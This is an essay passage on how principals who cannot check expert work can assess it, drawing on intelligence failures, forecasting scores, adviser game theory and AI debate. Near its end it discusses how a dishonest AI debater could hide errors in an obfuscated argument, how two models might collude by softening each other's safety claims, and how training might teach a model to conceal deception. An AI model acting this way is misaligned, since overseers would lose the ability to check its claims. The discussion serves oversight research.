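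A minister who knows the scale will still take an "unlikely" attack seriously, because it may have a two-in-five chance. But the scale is crude for rare catastrophes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, complain that words such as "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. ODNI's lowest band stops at 1%, so analysts have no approved word for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of nuclear attack.

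### What a judgment rests on

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that judgment, which depends on how well supported it is. Analysts might judge a coup 70% likely after reading six months of the plotters' messages or after hearing a rumor from one embassy driver, but they should be much less confident in the second case. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A minister who hears "high confidence that a coup is likely" may remember only that a coup is coming.

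Analysts also have to describe their sources, including how a source knows something, whether anyone has checked it, and what the source might gain by lying. They have to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, say what new facts would change their minds, and report any important disagreement from another agency. A minister can use this information without being able to do the analysis herself. For example, she can ask why a judgment depends on one informant, or notice that the agency with the best experts dissents.

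Many of these rules respond to the failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the September 11, 2001 attacks led Congress to require, in 2004, that someone evaluate how well the agencies express uncertainty. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

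### Iraq's weapons and the informant called Curveball

The 2002 estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and did not find the weapons. A presidential commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons. It blamed poor collection, analytical errors, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption.

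The judgment about biological weapons depended heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile laboratories for producing germ weapons. German intelligence handled him and passed on what he said, but did not let American officers question him before the war. US military intelligence circulated about a hundred reports based on his story. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made it up.

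A policymaker can easily mistake a hundred reports from one man for a lot of evidence. Suppose she initially thinks the laboratories are as likely to exist as not, and that a report of them is four times as likely if they exist as if they don't. After one report, she should put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. After three independent reports, she should put them at 64 to 1, or over 98%. But if all three come from the same man, she should stay near 80%, and if she learns that he invented the story, she should go back to 50%. She can only calculate this correctly if someone tells her where the reports came from.

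The daily briefs made the mistake more likely. The commission found that they overstated the case by using attention-grabbing headlines and repeating questionable data, and that they were, if anything, more alarmist than the full estimate. The estimate at least had room for caveats and dissent. A president who read a short item in the briefs every few weeks could easily think the evidence was accumulating.

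A recorded dissent helps a policymaker only if she reads it and knows how to weigh it. In the estimate's dissents, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought that some aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium. Most agencies disagreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. A policymaker who counted agencies would have sided with the majority, but she might have hesitated if she had asked which of them knew most about centrifuges.

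### The dossier loses its caveats

A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the same failure in Britain. For its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the committee obtained a full list of the underlying intelligence, including reports the agencies had rejected, and compared it with the assessments ministers had received. Ministers could hardly have done this themselves before the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee found that Britain had relied too much on questionable human sources and that the Secret Intelligence Service had not checked them properly.

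British intelligence had also received Curveball's story through the Germans, so London and Washington agreed partly because they were relying on the same source. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, adds in its summary of the review that after the war officials had to withdraw the claim that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote one of its main assessments on Iraq partly for military planners, who have good reason to prepare for the worst. In September 2002, the government used these cautious judgments in a public dossier, but combined points and dropped qualifications. The best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler's committee thought this claim should not have appeared in that form, and PBS (2004) quotes the committee's criticism of Prime Minister Tony Blair for describing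 the dossier as "extensive, detailed and authoritative". RFE/RL (2004) reported the committee's conclusion that readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

At least one expert had objected in time. Brian Jones, who led a group of weapons specialists in British defence intelligence, thought the dossier's language on chemical weapons was too strong. His superiors told him that another report settled the matter but was too secret for him to see. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that report after the war. Secrecy had kept the evidence from one of the few people who could have challenged it, so Jones, like the minister, was relying on intelligence he could not check.

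### Pressing analysts and pressuring them

Policymakers who cannot verify an assessment can still question the analysts who wrote it. The WMD Commission wanted them to do this "sometimes to the point of discomfort", making analysts explain what they did not know and what else might be true. It insisted that such questioning was not politicization. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence on Iraq, and thought the analysts had told the president what they believed but were mistaken.

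The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign-policy think tank, objected that the commission's mandate was deliberately narrow. The commission had examined the agencies but not how the White House had used and influenced their work. Carnegie argued that nobody could therefore say whether policymakers had pushed the analysts too little or too much. This seems a fair objection to the commission's advice, since an analyst may sincerely believe something partly because everyone above him expects it.

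ODNI's rules forbid analysts to shape a judgment to suit a policy. An analyst who feels pressure to do so can complain inside her own agency and then to an ombuds. The ombuds is a senior official who handles such complaints confidentially and can start an inquiry. The ombuds is meant to work independently but reports to a deputy of the Director of National Intelligence, so this protection looks weak if the pressure comes from the director.

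In 2025 President Donald Trump invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, arguing that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In April the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US estimates, judged that the government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States, though FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials were involved. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Democrats in Congress saw this as punishment for an unwelcome finding. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence.

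The dismissals alone don't show which account is right. An outsider would need to know whether the council had reasoned badly, and whether Gabbard would have dismissed its leaders for equally bad reasoning that supported the president. Whatever her reasons, other analysts may have learned to be careful about unwelcome conclusions.

For intelligence work, the direction test therefore has to treat questions and answers separately. A policymaker should be able to change which questions analysts study. But if their answers also change to match what she wants, they are the yes-men described earlier, and she learns nothing from them.

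### Abbottabad and the average of two urns

In spring 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Officers had found it by following a man they thought was his former courier, but a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse might have lived there instead. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how President Barack Obama's advisers tried to estimate the odds that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most people said around 80%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. A few went as low as 40% or 30%.

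Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". He concluded that the chances were about fifty-fifty.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have found the figures less confusing. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble. You have to choose between two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%. You have half a chance of picking each, so your chance of winning is

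½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%

If you find estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable, you should act as if the chance were 60%. If you act as if it were 50%, you are giving the lower estimate more weight, even if you don't mean to. If you find the higher estimate twice as believable, you should act as if the chance were 67%. The simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above the president's even odds.

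People often dislike betting on vague odds and lower their estimates to be safe. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this confuses how likely something is with whether to act on it. A president may well decide that a 69% chance is too low to justify a dangerous raid, but that decision does not make the chance 50%. Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. One success can't show which figure was better, since an event with even odds happens half the time.

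Averaging is right only if the advisers are judging the same evidence, as Obama's mostly were. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which two analysts have different evidence. Both initially give a country a 5% chance of attacking its neighbor. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of large air force exercises and goes to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts would give a higher estimate than either. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, the combined chance is about 84%.

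A policymaker with several estimates has to find out what each is based on. She should average her advisers' estimates if they have read the same file differently, but be more confident than any one of them if they have separate evidence that points the same way. With Curveball, policymakers risked treating repetitions of the same evidence as separate evidence.

A policymaker also has to decide whom to believe. The lowest figure on Abbottabad came from a "Red Team" told to be skeptical, similar to the 1976 Team B exercise in which outsiders challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give that figure less weight. They suggest that analysts judge one another's credibility, or appoint a colleague to do it, and give the president one number. A single number would be clearer, and analysts probably know their colleagues' habits better than the president does. But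 depending on the weights, the four figures above can produce any answer from 40% to 95%, so whoever sets the weights would have much of the control over the number.

### How far could the estimate move?

Friedman and Zeckhauser also think labels such as "medium confidence" give policymakers little help. The two would rather have analysts say how much new information could change an estimate, which they call its responsiveness.

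Suppose analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%. In one scenario, they have tried everything, and after another month of study they are equally likely to say 60%, 70% or 80%. In a second scenario, surveillance already under way has a 35% chance of proving within the month that he is there and a 15% chance of proving that he isn't. Otherwise the estimate stays at 70%. The president has little reason to wait in the first scenario but a good reason in the second, unless he thinks bin Laden will notice the surveillance and leave.

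The possible future estimates have to average out at today's figure. In the surveillance scenario,

35% × 100% + 15% × 0% + 50% × 70% = 70%

If the estimates the analysts expect to give later average 80%, and their current estimate is lower, they already expect to become more confident and should raise their estimate now. A president who knows nothing about Pakistan can do this check by hand. It will catch some muddled reasoning, but not reasoning that is consistent and wrong.

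### Scoring the analysts

To catch those, someone has to compare forecasts with what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. From 2005 to 2011, the analysts put numbers on many of their forecasts in internal drafts. The finished reports left the numbers out, so ministers never saw them.

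Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts. In 94% of them, the analysts judged the actual outcome more likely than not, and they rarely gave probabilities near 50%. The study also used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

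The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions, and the Canadian questions may have been easier. But the analysts also did well on the questions that Mandel and Barnes's coders rated as harder.

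The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When they said 75%, they should have said about 90%. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy, perhaps because they expected to have to defend their answers. Correcting for this reduced their average miscalibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own record. A minister who already adjusts for her analysts' caution would also have to stop, or the forecasts would be corrected twice.

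Few intelligence agencies keep records of how accurate their analysts' forecasts are. Analysts seldom state probabilities as numbers, nobody routinely tracks whether the forecast events happened, and some managers may not want to know the results. A minister therefore usually cannot tell whether her analysts deserve her trust, though she would need no expertise to understand a score of their accuracy.

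Even this unusually good record covers only 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. A quarter were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, and another 15% were forecasts of what would happen if something else happened first. Mandel and Barnes did not score either kind. Some of the other forecasts were too vague to be given a probability, and about a fifth of those with a probability had no clear outcome.

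### Keeping score of AI systems

AI systems readily give numerical forecasts, and several organizations already score them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI programs and professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published in December, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, far too small a difference to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual program. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

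Using more programs did not improve the forecasts. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a principal who wants an AI forecaster should use the programs' scores to choose one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, a company that employs them, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where the professionals were still competing in 2026.

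A developer can keep such a score for its own AI researchers by having a model predict the results of a thousand experiments before running them. If the model assigns a probability of 80% to a hundred of these predictions, the share that come true will show how accurate its 80% predictions are to within about eight percentage points, provided the experiments are reasonably independent. The developer can then correct for overconfidence, as Mandel and Barnes did for underconfidence. Each new model would need a new record, but compiling it might take days instead of the six years the Canadian record covers.

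The developer can also find out what a model's conclusion depends on by giving one copy of the model the whole file and another copy the same file without the suspect source. If the estimate falls from 90% to 50%, the conclusion depends on that source. People who did not know which source to suspect could remove each one in turn. They would not have to understand the evidence, but they would have to recognize when several documents came from the same source.

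The same method can reveal pressure from superiors. If an executive asks a model to reconsider an unwelcome finding, the developer's logs can preserve the request and both versions of the report. Such logs are much easier to verify than analysts' accounts of a tense meeting, but they protect the public only if someone outside the executive's control can read them.

### Claims that never resolve

A forecasting record helps least with many of the claims that matter most in alignment research. Suppose an AI researcher reports that a training method has removed a model's tendency to deceive, rather than taught the model to hide it. This is an explanation, like the quarter of Canadian judgments that nobody scored, and there is no date by which everyone will be able to see whether it was right. Suppose the AI researcher adds that the model would remain safe if the company gave it control of its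 own computers. If the company refuses, nobody learns whether that was true. If the company agrees and sees no trouble for a year, the claim may still be false, because the trouble may be hidden or yet to come.

Acting on a good warning can also make it impossible to score. If a model predicts a dangerous failure and the developer cancels the project, no one learns whether the prediction was right. A developer that scores only the predictions it can check may come to favor models that make short-range predictions with little risk of being wrong.

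A model's record on experiments is some evidence about its other claims, because a forecaster who is careless about one subject may be careless about another. The evidence is weak if the subjects differ a lot. The model may also have been trained on questions whose answers become known, while developers have no score to use for training it on other questions.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness suggests a partial way around this. Nobody can score the claim that a safety argument is sound, but a developer can ask the model to estimate the chance that three specialists would find a serious flaw in the argument in a week of study. The developer can then pay specialists to study a random sample of the arguments and score the model's estimates against what they find. An executive who could not follow any of the arguments could still learn how well the model can identify weaknesses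 in its own work. However, the score would only measure how well the model predicts the specialists' findings. If an argument has a flaw that no specialist would notice, the model could score well by predicting that they will approve it.

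## Setting experts against one another

A principal who cannot judge an expert's advice can ask a rival expert to attack it. Courts rely on this, and so do governments in which the finance ministry looks for weaknesses in other ministries' budgets. How much the rival adds depends on how much the principal could learn from one adviser alone.

### One adviser who wants a little more

Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on a sea wall. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100 million, and only her engineer knows it. He likes big walls, so he always prefers to spend $10 million more than the right amount.

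If she believed her adviser's figures, he would add $10 million to each of them. Once she learned to subtract $10 million, he would add $20 million, and eventually she would learn nothing from the figures. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that an adviser like this can still give her some information, but only by being vague. In effect, he divides the possible amounts into ranges and reports which range contains the true amount.

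Here the engineer can report one of two ranges, "under $30 million" or "over $30 million", and the minister spends the middle of the reported range, either $15 million or $65 million. If the right amount is exactly $30 million, the engineer wants the minister to spend $40 million. That is $25 million away from both options, so he doesn't care which range he reports. If the right amount is lower, he prefers $15 million, and if it is higher, he prefers $65 million, so he has no reason to lie.

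Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that, in examples of this kind, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias. The engineer's ranges are 30 and 70 long, a difference of 40. A third range would not fit, because three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 40 + 80 = 120, and only 100 is available. If he wanted only $5 million extra, he could use three ranges, about 13, 33 and 53 long. If he wanted $25 million extra or more, he could not credibly tell her anything.

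With two ranges, the minister's typical error (the root mean square) is about $18 million, compared with $29 million without advice. But if she let the engineer choose the amount, she would overspend by $10 million every time. In this example she does better by handing over the decision than by keeping it and discounting what he says.

A funder may also do better by asking an expert to compare projects instead of asking whether each one is good. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses. The buyer can't rely on his praise for either product, but he has no reason to lie about which is better. In the example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A laboratory that would call any of its projects excellent might still rank them honestly, provided it didn't care which one the funder chose.

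### A second adviser who wants less

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) models a principal who consults two fully informed advisers, one after the other. Consulting both never helps her if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, letting them rebut each other may bring out the whole truth.

Suppose a treasury official also knows the right amount for the sea wall but always wants to spend $10 million less. The minister asks him and the engineer to write down the right figure separately. If the figures match, she will spend that amount. If they differ, she will choose something extreme that both men would hate, the kind of threat Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders". As long as each expects the other to be honest, neither can gain by lying.

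With two engineers who both like big walls, this would work only if they didn't collude. They could agree to add $10 million each, and both would be happier. The engineer and the treasury official have no such deal to make, because any change in the figure that pleases one hurts the other.

The threat is less practical when advisers make honest mistakes, because the minister would end up with an absurd wall whenever two careful estimates differed. *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, by Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, studies experts with imperfect information and a principal who must accept one expert's proposal unchanged. In that setting, the principal does better with two experts who share a bias than with two who have opposite biases.

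Suppose a client hires one of two contractors who both like to overbuild, and she always picks the smaller proposal. Each contractor knows that he wins only when his rival proposes more, probably because the rival saw signs that the job needed more. Each therefore proposes even more than he otherwise would, but picking the smaller proposal offsets some of this and uses both contractors' information. If one contractor likes to overbuild and the other to underbuild, she picks the underbuilder nearly every time and learns little from the other. Rivals with opposite interests are therefore most useful to a client who can combine what they tell her. A minister who has to choose between two finished designs may be unable to do this.

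### Why advocates may search harder

In the cases so far, the experts already know the answer. Often, though, someone has to look for it, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argued that two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) set out the argument and extended it.

Suppose the transport minister can raise the speed limit on a railway line, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and evidence for lowering it. If both are found, they cancel out and she leaves the limit alone. She wants to hire someone to look for both, but no court could enforce a contract that paid for good evidence, so she can tie the fee only to her decision.

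Suppose the minister hires one investigator, who finds evidence for raising the limit. If the investigator keeps looking and also finds evidence against raising it, the limit stays where it is, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. To keep the investigator looking, the minister would have to pay more for an unchanged limit than for a higher one. But then the investigator could collect the larger fee without looking at all, so no fee based on the decision will get the investigator to search for evidence on both sides.

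Two advocates are easier to pay. Suppose each search costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something. The advocate for a higher limit earns a fee only if the limit goes up, which happens when he finds evidence and his rival doesn't. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so a fee of about $4,170 is just enough, on average, to cover the cost of his search. The same fee is enough for his rival.

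Beniers and colleagues noticed that when both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and stops looking, unless the minister also pays him for keeping the limit unchanged. Having them search in turn costs her less, because she can set the second advocate's fee after seeing what the first has found, but it takes longer. Most European countries budget in this order, with ministries first making the case for spending and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

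The argument applies to people who look for evidence only because they are paid to. A conscientious investigator may look at both sides for a flat wage. The argument also assumes that advocates cannot forge or hide evidence, and that the minister recognizes good evidence when she sees it. The last assumption is the most doubtful when the principal cannot follow the work.

### Second opinions on a broken computer

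The easiest way to use rival experts is to get a second opinion. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (*Reveal it or conceal it*, 2020) tested its value by sending undercover customers to 103 German computer repair shops. Each customer brought the same model of computer with two ruined memory modules. The fault took some effort to diagnose because the computer gave only a coded beep. A fair repair would cost about €200, and a replacement computer €750.

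When customers mentioned no other opinion, 25 of 33 shops (76%) fixed the computer. Four called it irreparable, and four suggested trying another shop. Other customers told the shop that a competitor had already found a hardware problem, or had found the computer irreparable. These shops fixed the computer about as often (74%) but charged more for a successful repair, an average of €228 compared with €189. Theory suggested that hearing about another opinion would make shops work harder or charge less. Perhaps the shops inferred that the job was hard, or that the customer was running out of alternatives.

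Bindra and colleagues then used these results to calculate each strategy's average cost to a customer, including a new computer when a shop wrongly recommended one. Visiting one shop cost €277. Mentioning another opinion raised this to €347. Visiting two shops without telling either about the other, and taking the cheaper offer, cost €223.

The customer saved because visiting a second shop made her less likely to throw away a computer that someone could fix. About 24% of single visits produced no repair, but if shops err independently, two visits will both fail only about 6% of the time. The saving did not come from price competition, since the cheaper of two repair quotes was on average only €27 below a single quote, less than the €38 fee for another diagnosis.

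These customers could tell a good answer from a bad one by switching the computer on. When shops disagreed, they could simply choose the one that offered a repair. A minister has no such easy rule when one engineer says a dam is safe and another says it isn't.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces the worry to Plato's Socrates, who wondered whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out which witness was there and which has good eyesight. Goldman found five kinds of similar evidence about experts.

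The minister can listen to the engineers argue. She won't follow the technical claims, but she may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. But quick, confident answers may show only that an engineer is good at debating. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also calls novices' attempts to settle the technical question themselves extremely unpromising, because training gives experts such an advantage.

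A non-expert can count how many other engineers agree with each side. This helps only if those engineers reached their views at least partly independently. Ten engineers who repeat whatever their old professor believes add little evidence beyond the professor's own opinion, much as a hundred reports from Curveball were still the word of one informant.

She can check credentials, such as degrees, licenses and prizes, which record what other experts thought of each engineer. But she has to trust the people who award them, and on a serious question both engineers will probably be well qualified.

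A non-expert can look for the experts' interests and biases. If a dam's owner pays the engineer who calls it safe, she has a reason to discount his view. But he may still be right, and the engineer who disagrees with him may hope for a contract to build a replacement. Comparing engineers will not reveal a bias that the whole profession shares.

Finally, she can look at their track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. The method fails when outcomes are rare or take a long time to appear, as with dams, most of which stand for decades whether or not their engineers were careful.

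Several of these checks can fail together. If a mistaken school of thought dominates a field, its members will outnumber the critics, award one another the prizes and share the same bias. Only the arguments and the track record might then favor the critics, and a novice would struggle to judge the arguments.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret files his own analysts used. The outsiders, who became known as Team B, worked in three panels. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the most influential one, which covered Soviet objectives. The organizers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

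Pipes's panel argued that the CIA counted weapons but neglected what Soviet leaders meant to do with them, and that it assumed those leaders thought like Americans. This criticism of method was reasonable, but the panel's own estimates were poor. Anne Hessing Cahn (1993), in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*, compared them with what later became known. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, a claim that no lack of evidence could have refuted.

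An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. A president who split the difference between the two teams would therefore often have been further from the truth than one who ignored Team B. The exercise pushed estimates only upward, and nobody set up a third team to argue that the CIA was exaggerating.

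Team B's members believed what they wrote, but a principal who has no sincere critic at hand may appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan whatever he thinks of it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups with one of three kinds of devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Other experiments by Nemeth and colleagues suggested that an assigned critic can even lead people to think up more arguments for the view they already hold.

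An appointed critic is still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. But to get sincere dissent, a principal has to find people who already disagree and make it safe for them to speak.

### Two models and a weaker judge

AI debate applies the adversarial method of the courtroom to AI systems. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for different answers to a question before a human judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model and penalizes the losing one. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so both models would learn to argue honestly.

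A debate can also save the judge most of the work. Suppose a model presents a calculation of 1,000 steps with one mistake. Its opponent disputes the result, and the judge asks both for the correct value at step 500. If they agree on that value, the mistake comes later, and if they disagree, it comes earlier. Each such question halves the number of steps that could contain the mistake, so after about ten questions the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, this kind of argument lets a judge settle problems far too large to check directly.

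In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had not had time to read properly. Debate worked better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not see. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges choosing between two answers were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. The accuracy of weaker AI judges rose from 48% to 76%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, for example because they wrote several versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most convincing.

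In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of question, using only AI judges. Judges always did better with debate than with a single adviser that argued for an answer assigned at random. They also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Where the judge had the same information but less ability, as in mathematics and logic, the results were mixed.

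In the story experiments, a debater could win by showing the judge a sentence she had not seen. But the transport minister had already read page 900 without understanding it, so quoting it to her would achieve little.

Later studies tested debate under harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. People were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. The gain was smaller for people who began with skeptical views, but they also moved toward the correct answers. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a much stronger system. The gap in strength was one at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in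 eleven games. Oversight succeeded in 52% of cases in a debate game, compared with 9% to 14% in three other games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code. Debate had the highest success rate, but a check that fails nearly half the time is too unreliable to justify releasing a dangerous system.

### When the honest side can lose

Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by building an argument so large that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In the 1,000-step calculation, the honest debater could always work out the correct value at step 500, but a long argument about how a new model will behave may have no equivalent value to work out.

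*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computation than its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that tiny changes in those estimates don't change its conclusion. It is an open question how many arguments about AI safety are stable in this sense.

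The judge must also be able to decide whichever question the debate narrows to. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is possible for much of alignment research. A debate about whether the next model is safe might narrow to how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model can show about the next one. Experts may disagree about this smaller question just as much as about the original. Breaking up the problem still helps if people judge the smaller questions better, but Bowkis and colleagues think it is unknown how often they do.

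They also point out that debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain evidence. Suppose four studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all four mislead is 1 in 10,000. If all four rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance is 1 in 10. A judge who heard a separate debate about each study could rule correctly four times and still be far too confident that the model is safe. To prevent this, the opponent would have to argue that the studies could all mislead for the same reason, and the judge would have to estimate how likely that is.

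Finally, the debaters have to be real opponents. Rewarding one at the other's expense gives them opposite interests during training, as the engineer and the treasury official had. But if two models both wanted the company to trust AI systems more, they might go easy on each other's safety claims, like two engineers who both like big walls and agree to inflate their figures. Debaters may also fail to expose a mistake because they both make it, which is more likely if they are copies of one model.

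A developer can test for some of this more easily than a court can. It can make each model argue both sides of the same question to find out whether the judge is following the evidence or the better speaker, whereas a court can't retry a case with the lawyers swapped. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use a model to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. In a debate about such papers, the developer would know which errors the opponent should have raised. If the opponent didn't raise one, the developer would still have to find out whether the opponent had missed it or chosen not to mention it.

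## Second opinions from copies of the same AI model

A developer that doubts an AI researcher's result can ask another copy of the same model to check it. Asking a hundred copies and counting their votes is almost as easy. The copies have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but they can give different answers because a model picks its words partly at random.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

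In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority of jurors choosing between two answers is right more often than a single juror, provided that each juror is right more often than not and they err independently. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If the transport minister asks engineers who err independently and are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. The theorem is attractive to a principal who cannot judge the work, because she only has to count the answers.

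The theorem needs the independence. If nine engineers all learned the same faulty method from the same textbook and always err together, their majority is right 70% of the time, like any one of them. Most real panels fall somewhere in between, and statisticians describe them by an effective number of opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of panel members and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two members' errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent opinions. If copies of a model had a correlation of 0.9, a hundred of them would be worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or 1.11. A larger panel would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.11 in this case.

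The formula is exact for averaging numerical estimates, but only a guide to how often a majority vote will be right. It also covers only correlation that comes from shared mistakes. Grant reviewers' scores can also correlate because the reviewers have all noticed that a proposal is good, and that correlation is desirable.

### Slips and misconceptions

A copy can be wrong because of a slip, such as a dropped minus sign. Another copy probably won't make the same slip, so voting or averaging removes it. A copy can also be wrong because the model learned something false, and then every copy shares the error. If a tunnel will cost $100 million and three copies estimate $9 million, $10 million and $11 million, the average is still a tenth of the true cost, and the close agreement makes it look reliable.

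Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of their error copies of the same model share. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies worth 1.10 independent opinions. Averaging thirty copies' answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Without the shared part of the error, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%.

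The copies had not influenced one another. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the copies' remaining errors were unrelated. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the shared error.

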